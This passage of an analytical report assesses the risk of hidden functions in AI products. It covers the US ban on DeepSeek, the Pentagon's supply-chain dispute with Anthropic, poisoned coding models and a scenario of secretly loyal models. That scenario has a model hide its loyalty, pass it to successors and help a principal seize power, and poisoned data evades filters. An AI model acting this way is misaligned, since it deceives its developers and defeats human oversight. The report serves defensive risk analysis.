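DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a council of officials from several agencies assess risky suppliers and recommend action. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, DHS can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The law's first order, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a cybersecurity company.

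The order bars civilian agencies from buying products from DeepSeek or its affiliates and requires them to remove any they already have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not apply to national security systems, but a separate law of December 2025 covers many of those. One section of that law, reproduced in AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*, requires intelligence agencies and their contractors to remove DeepSeek's application. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

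DHS gave four main reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems.
- DeepSeek's service collects personal information and may track its users.
- Officials or contractors could send sensitive information to China by typing it into DeepSeek's apps.
- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and researchers had found serious flaws in the iPhone app.

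Agencies had to remove the products immediately or request an exception within 60 days, with a "compelling justification". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides on these requests. The 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice, if they run from the order's date, but end on 19 December if they run from the notice. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the notice that settles which start date applies.

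China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade, according to the Associated Press. The Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against anything that caused China substantive harm, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

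The hardest part for agencies will be finding products that other companies built on DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls this a major tracking challenge. When DHS banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017, it gave agencies 30 days to identify the software before they had to plan its removal, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Orders Federal Government To Stop Using Kaspersky Software*. Kaspersky's software was easier to find than products built on DeepSeek because it usually had Kaspersky's name on it.

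Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* notes that contractors must check for new FASC orders at least every three months. That may be often enough for a ban on a supplier, but it would have been too slow to catch the altered LiteLLM packages, which were gone within hours.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also used supply-chain powers against an American company. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology. MeriTalk reported that he gave some agencies six months to phase it out. PubK's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* lists the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services among the agencies that began removing it immediately. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain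 risk.

In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company thought the military was crossing Anthropic's limits. One lawyer suggested that a future update could contain a kill switch. Anthropic replied that it had no such switch and no access to Claude once the model was running on the military's classified networks. It also said it could not install an update there without approval from both the government and the company that hosts the model.

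Anthropic's answer is convincing about the installed model, if its description of the networks is accurate. It is less convincing about updates, because officials would be approving weights they can't fully inspect, as they would with any other AI company's model. Officials also can't infer much from Anthropic's refusal about whether it would tamper with Claude. Anthropic stated its limits openly, whereas a company that planned to sabotage the military would have had good reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

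Courts have split over the designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge rejected one that rested on a law about military purchasing. In September, an appeals court upheld another that rested on a different part of the 2018 Act from the one DHS used against DeepSeek. That part lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without an order like the one against DeepSeek. Early in the dispute, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* noted that no such order against Anthropic had been published.

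The September ruling therefore leaves the Pentagon with a legal basis for excluding Claude. It also lets an agency treat a domestic company as a supply-chain risk without evidence that the company has tampered with anything. The government can then act quickly against a company that does hide functions in its products, but it can also easily use the same power against one that has only annoyed it.

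### What country bans achieve

A ban on one country's suppliers removes the danger that its government will order them to hide a function. It doesn't require proof of wrongdoing, which is an advantage when tests can't establish intent. If it comes early enough, it can also keep buyers from becoming dependent on those suppliers. Small telephone companies kept buying Huawei's equipment for years after the first warnings, which added to the cost of removing it later.

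Banning a company's AI products doesn't stop someone from hiding functions in products that are still allowed. A Chinese intruder in an American company's systems could do this, and so could criminals and protesters. A ban on one Chinese company also doesn't cover others. For example, the DeepSeek order excludes Alibaba, although Hirundo and Booz Allen found some of the largest differences in code security in Alibaba's Qwen models.

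The cost depends on how good the alternatives are. Zhang cites CNBC figures for OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models have processed more than 30 per cent of American companies' text there every week since early February 2026, with a peak of 46 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, so the figures overstate how much American companies in general depend on Chinese models. They still suggest that many companies would pay more or get less under a wider ban. Zhang also quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese analyst who expects costs to rise substantially for American agencies and their contractors. Ma has an obvious side in the dispute, but the House committees also describe the Chinese models as cheap and competitive.

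A ban can make a product harder to inspect. An agency that replaces an open-weight Chinese model with a hosted American one can no longer scan the weights or keep a fixed copy.

Some companies instead run DeepSeek's open weights on their own computers. No prompts then go to DeepSeek's servers and nobody has to use its app, which leaves only DHS's concern about the models themselves. The DHS order still covers products built on DeepSeek wherever they run, which makes sense only if that concern is serious enough to justify the order on its own.

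I think running the weights locally is an adequate substitute for a ban when the main worry is leaked data and the customer also blocks the model's network access. It suits work that people can check, such as sorting support tickets or summarising public documents. It is not enough for writing security software or advising officials on China, because a planted flaw or slant would still be in the weights. A narrow ban for that kind of work seems justified even without proof of a backdoor. For most other uses, disclosing the base model and limiting its access would protect customers at a lower cost.

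The table shows how well each control works against each of the four kinds of actor. "Companies" means companies that hide a function in their own product. A state that controls a developer is in much the same position.

| Control | States | Companies | Hacktivists | Criminal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and checksums | Moderate against changes after release; none if the state controls the developer | None, but they tie the company to what it released | Strong against altered copies; none against a maintainer | Strong against altered copies; weak if the group controls the release system |
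| Component lists | Weak as prevention; useful for finding affected products | Weak, since the company writes the list | Useful for clean-up | Useful for clean-up, if customers act within hours |
| Training-data records | Moderate; they help to trace poison after discovery | Weak without an outside auditor | Moderate | Little use, since criminals rarely poison training data |
| Separation of duties and logs | Strong against one recruit; weaker against several | Weak if managers agree to the plan | Strong against a lone employee | Strong against one stolen login; weak against several |
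| Limits on what a model can reach | Strong against data theft; weak against flawed code or slanted advice | Same as for states | Strong against destructive commands | Strong against password theft |
| Bans by supplier or country | Strong against a banned country's developers; none against break-ins elsewhere | Strong if the ban names the company | None | None |

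## How likely and how harmful the threat is from each actor

Few customers can afford every control against every actor, so it helps to know which actors are likely to hide a function in a product and how much damage each could do. Nobody has reliable statistics on either question, partly because nobody can count the functions that are still hidden. But customers can roughly estimate the likelihood from each actor's incentives and the damage from past attacks on ordinary software.

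### When hiding a function pays

An actor gains from planting a function when

*s* × *G* > *C* + *d* × *a* × *L*

On the left, *s* is the chance that the function survives and works, and *G* is the gain if it does. On the right, *C* is the cost of planting it, *d* is the chance that somebody discovers it, *a* is the chance that investigators then trace it to the actor, and *L* is what the actor loses if they do. Secrets and publicity have no market price, so *G* is measured by the most the actor would pay for the result.

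The numbers below are illustrative guesses that show which term matters most to each actor.

| Case | *s* | *G* | *C* | *d* | *a* | *L* | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, in a foreign coding model | 0.3 | $1bn | $10m | 0.5 | 0.5 | $200m | $300m | $60m |
| Large company, in its own product | 0.9 | $100m | $1m | 0.3 | 0.95 | $5bn | $90m | $1.4bn |
| Hacktivist, in a software package | 0.3 | $50,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | $500,000 | $15,000 | $151,000 |
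| Criminal group, in a model's weights | 0.05 | $1m | $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1m | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Criminal group, in a software package | 0.5 | $200,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | $1m | $100,000 | $60,000 |

**States.** The gain is large enough that the state comes out ahead even if discovery and tracing are both certain, because $300 million is still more than $10 million plus $200 million. It would hold back only if the gain fell below $200 million or the loss rose above about $1.2 billion.

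States that carry out attacks have lost fairly little as a result. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wrecked computers around the world. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States officially blamed Russia almost eight months later and "vaguely threatened retaliation". Russia denied responsibility. An operation may also cost less than it seems. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out that states build reusable tools, so one more attack costs much less than developing everything from scratch.

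For **companies**, whether hiding a function pays depends mainly on how much they could lose. Investigators would almost certainly trace the function to the company, since it is in the company's own product. With these numbers, hiding it pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 2 per cent. Volkswagen's managers may have believed their risk was that low. A struggling start-up with the same chances and planting cost could still expect to profit because it has less to lose. If it has only $20 million to lose and $10 million to gain, its expected gain is $9 million and its expected cost is $6.7 million.

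**Hacktivists.** Protesters want people to discover the hidden function, so whether planting it is worthwhile depends on the chance of being traced. That chance must be below about 3 per cent. Someone who posts poisoned text from an anonymous account might stay under that limit, but the known maintainer of a package could not. Being traced matters much less if the act is probably legal, such as putting faulty text on one's own website.

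**Criminal groups.** A backdoor in a model has the larger payoff in the table, but a gang is much less likely to succeed with it than with a package. The backdoor's chance of success, *s*, would have to triple for the plan to break even, and even then the gang would do better with the package. The rule only compares a plan with doing nothing, while a real gang can choose another crime. Packages are also attractive because the stolen keys can give access to more packages, as PyPI notes.

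### Where the rule fails

Some people act even when they expect to lose. Brandon Nozaki Miller sabotaged node-ipc, a package everyone knew he maintained, so he had almost no chance of staying anonymous. We could make the rule fit his case by counting his satisfaction as part of *G*, but then we could make it fit any decision after the fact, and it would be useless for prediction.

Actors also make mistakes. An intruder who poisons public data has little idea what *s* is, and a company that has never been caught may think *d* is close to zero. NotPetya spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets, apparently by accident, and infected computers in Russia too. A hidden function can likewise do much more damage than its author wanted.

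Whoever decides may not bear the loss either. Suppose a state orders its own AI company to hide a function. The chance of success rises to 0.8 and the cost falls to $5 million, but exposure could cost the country's AI industry $10 billion in exports. If *d* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.9, the expected cost is about $2.7 billion and the expected gain is only $800 million, so the country as a whole loses. An intelligence agency that counts only a tenth of the lost exports calculates an expected cost of about $275 million and goes ahead. An executive who expects to leave before anyone finds the function can discount the loss in the same way.

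### How researchers rank the actors

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model because states have strong motives, large resources and a record of similar operations, such as deploying Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely and leave criminals out. They expect a state to face diplomatic costs and perhaps sanctions, an insider to face prosecution, and a terrorist group to face military retaliation. If they are right, the most capable actor also faces the mildest punishment, which supports ranking states first.

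They don't treat companies as a separate category, although they count executives as insiders. They also expect AI tools to give moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required a government's resources. That could raise the total risk from weaker groups even if each attack remained fairly crude.

In later work Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads face weaker checks than other staff and will probably keep their jobs after AI has replaced most of their colleagues. Banerjee also expects several states to have recruits inside the leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own. This ranking differs from the earlier one mainly because it covers only loyalties that could help somebody take power, and a chief executive is much better placed to plant one than a terrorist group.

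RAND sorts attackers into five grades based on their resources, not on how likely they are to attack. It developed the grades in consultation with experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
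| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

The grades are only a rough guide to hidden functions, because RAND wrote them for the theft of model weights and left out poisoning and other tampering. A thief has to move terabytes of data out of the company, which the company can watch for. Someone who poisons public data needs no access to the company, so even a hobbyist can try. But tampering has to survive later training and stay hidden for months, while a thief is finished after copying the weights. A company that alters its own model doesn't need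 to attack anyone, so the scale has no grade for it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel about protecting AI companies' techniques, asked experts which attacks each grade of attacker could carry out. The experts rated attacks through the software supply chain as highly feasible for all five grades, but thought tampering with hardware was much harder for the two lowest.

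### What the record of cases supports

The public record of attacks on AI products fits that finding better than it fits Banerjee and Aarne's ranking. Criminals carried out most of the recorded attacks that caused losses, usually through the software around the model. The intruders who hijacked Microsoft's agent package in November 2026 released both malicious versions in about half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Leaving criminals out, as Banerjee and Aarne do, is therefore reasonable for model weights but would be a mistake for AI products as a whole.

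No public case shows a state planting a function in a language model. The evidence for ranking states first comes from other technology, such as Crypto AG's machines and SolarWinds' updates. It is good evidence that states have the motive and patience, but weaker evidence that they would choose to tamper with models when they have other ways to spy. An intern's disruption of model training at ByteDance supports Banerjee and Aarne's concern about insiders. No public case supports their moderate rating for terrorist groups.

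The public record is biased towards attacks that people notice, so it overrepresents criminals' quick thefts compared with states' long operations. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Those attacks were on computer systems in general, and the experts didn't say how many involved tampering with products. States should probably rank higher than the public cases alone suggest, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much higher.

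### What NotPetya cost

The damage from a hidden function depends on how many systems it reaches, what permissions it has there, how long it goes undiscovered, what its author wants, and whether the victims can undo its effects. The NotPetya attack helps set a scale because economists have measured its cost. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the attackers put a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting. NotPetya then spread from computer to computer without human help, partly through a leaked US National Security Agency tool. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

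NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its developers hadn't designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock the files, so victims could not get their files back by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. These companies reported about $1.8 billion in losses, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. By a conservative estimate, their customers lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times as much. Customers lost money even if NotPetya never infected their own computers, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

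Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post by the same economists, estimates the total damage at $10 billion. That may be too low, because the eight companies and their customers alone lost about $9.1 billion, without counting any Ukrainian companies, government agencies or hospitals.

The attackers' purpose greatly affected the harm. A spy with the same access would have left the computers working and copied their files, and the victims might have noticed nothing. The customers' losses also show the risk of depending on a single AI model. If the developer had to withdraw that model suddenly, a company that could switch to another would lose much less.

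### Two cases with numbers

A rough estimate of the damage from a hidden function is

damage = (items to check × cost of checking each) + (break-ins × loss from each)

One case is a credential-stealing package that somebody finds within hours. Martin's figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October 2026 version of LiteLLM is a realistic starting point. This estimate assumes that these downloads reached 10,000 computers with keys worth stealing and that replacing the keys costs $500 per computer. It also assumes that the thieves use 100 of the stolen accounts, at a loss of $50,000 per account, before the owners cancel the keys.

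The other case follows the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's study, in which a poisoned coding model adds flaws to American software for nine months. The flaws, which include mistakes in login checks and memory use, are rare enough to look like the normal errors of AI-written code. Assume that a million programmers use the model and that each makes 20 changes a week, or 780 million changes in 39 weeks. Checking each change costs $10 if other AI models do most of the work. The attackers carry out 100 major break-ins that each cause a loss of $50 million, less than a quarter of the average loss at the eight companies that NotPetya hit.

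| | Credential-stealing package | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until discovery | Hours | Nine months |
| Items to check | 10,000 computers | 780 million code changes |
| Cost of checking | $5 million | $7.8 billion |
| Break-ins | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from break-ins | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Total | $10 million | $12.8 billion |

The coding model does over a thousand times as much damage, and the total cost is somewhat higher than NotPetya's. Most of that cost comes from checking, because nobody knows which changes contain a flaw. If the model planted a flaw in one change out of 10,000, there would be 78,000 flaws, and attackers would still have 780 to use if reviewers caught 99 per cent of them. Planting a tenth as many flaws would make the model harder to catch without making the clean-up any cheaper. Finding the backdoor after one month instead of nine would cut the cost of checking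 to about $870 million.

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If people had to review every change at $100 each, checking alone would cost $78 billion. If the developer worked out the trigger, victims could limit their checks to the programs that contained it, which would cost much less.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a worse outcome, in which the country has to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch. That seems too pessimistic. Programmers normally keep a dated record of every change, so a company could list what the model wrote and restore or recheck those parts. Attackers who had already used a flaw to get in would be harder to deal with, because they could have left themselves other ways to return.

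In this scenario, the poison also has to get past the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a backdoor takes 250 documents and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker has to supply about 250,000 documents. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, these would make up only 0.00029 per cent of the training data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. A state could produce that many documents, but a useful coding backdoor could need far more than 250 to get through.

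### A secretly loyal model and the seizure of power

The most extreme harm would come from a secretly loyal model that helped its principal take control of a government. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse or warn the authorities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use models internally, argues that a small group with very advanced AI could carry one out with far less help from others. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power.

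A secret loyalty could extend that access beyond the company. Customers, including government agencies, would install the model themselves and trust it with their work. Banerjee expects such a model to behave well for a long time and use its position in the company to make its successors loyal too. It would act for its principal only once it had enough influence to succeed.

A model could pass on a loyalty through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from training examples that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only if both models started from the same base model. A model trained from scratch might not acquire the loyalty this way, so its predecessor would have to tamper with the new model's training more directly.

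The plan needs several conditions to hold at once. AI systems in late 2026 meet only some of them.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model understands and pursues the principal's interests | Met for narrow loyalties in open-weight models; nobody has publicly shown a broad one |
| It hides the loyalty from its developer | Partly met |
| The loyalty survives later training | Shown for some backdoors, not for a broad loyalty |
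| It can make its successors loyal | Not shown |
| It can do AI research alone, persuade people far better than humans can, or control enough machines to use force | Not met, although AI does a growing share of AI research |

Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger had trained into them, but checks of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. A more skilled attacker might evade such checks. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers gave it an exact description of how the attack worked.

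Banerjee thinks any one of the three abilities in the last row could be enough to cause catastrophic harm, and expects automated AI research to come first. People still direct that research and decide which models to release. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments, which is some way short of superhuman persuasion.

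There are several objections to the argument:

- **Soldiers still have to obey.** *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of the military, holds that AI can contribute to a coup but cannot bring one about by coordination alone. Military units decide whether to comply partly by judging who seems to be in control and who else will support them. This is a strong objection to a sudden coup with present-day armies. It is weaker if AI controls the messages on which officers base that judgement, or if machines replace many of the soldiers.
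- **Competing models could expose the loyalty.** A government could compare several companies' models, but this protection disappears if one company gets far ahead, which Banerjee considers more likely than not.
- **The loyalty might go wrong.** Training a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects could make it favour dictators in general, and people would notice. The narrow loyalties tested so far did not spread in this way, but broader ones might.
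- **The plot would leave evidence.** Somebody has to tell an AI researcher or a human engineer to plant the loyalty, and a company can monitor those instructions. An executive who can switch off the monitoring is harder to stop.

An executive with enough control over an openly obedient model might not need to give it a secret loyalty. The scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* depends on privileged access and a lack of oversight. A search for hidden functions would not detect this threat, because the model would be following instructions.

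A gradual takeover seems more plausible than a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of coups. A loyal model could help such a leader by slanting advice or identifying opponents, without having to command soldiers.

The decision rule offers little reassurance here, because the gain could be enormous and a principal who succeeded would control the courts and police that might have imposed the loss. Deterrence therefore works only if somebody is likely to discover the loyalty before the principal takes power. The danger appears low for systems in use in 2026, because the last two conditions in the table are not met. It could rise quickly if AI comes to do most AI research, so developers have good reason to improve their checks before then.

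### Likelihood and harm by actor

The ratings below are judgements about the next few years, based on incentives and recorded cases. They separate a model's weights from the software around it because the likelihoods differ so much between the two.

| Actor | Likelihood in the weights | Likelihood in the surrounding software | Typical harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Moderate | High | Theft of secrets from selected targets | Simultaneous attacks on banks, power companies and armed forces, costing more than NotPetya |
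| Companies | Moderate for commercial bias, low for planted security flaws | Moderate | Slanted advice or worse service for some customers | An executive's secretly loyal model helps to take over a government |
| Hacktivists | Low | Moderate | Embarrassment, lost files and a few days of repairs | A destructive command that runs on hundreds of thousands of computers |
| Criminal groups | Low | Very high | Stolen credentials, at a cost of about $10 million for a large attack | Hundreds of millions of dollars in repairs, or the sale of access to a state |
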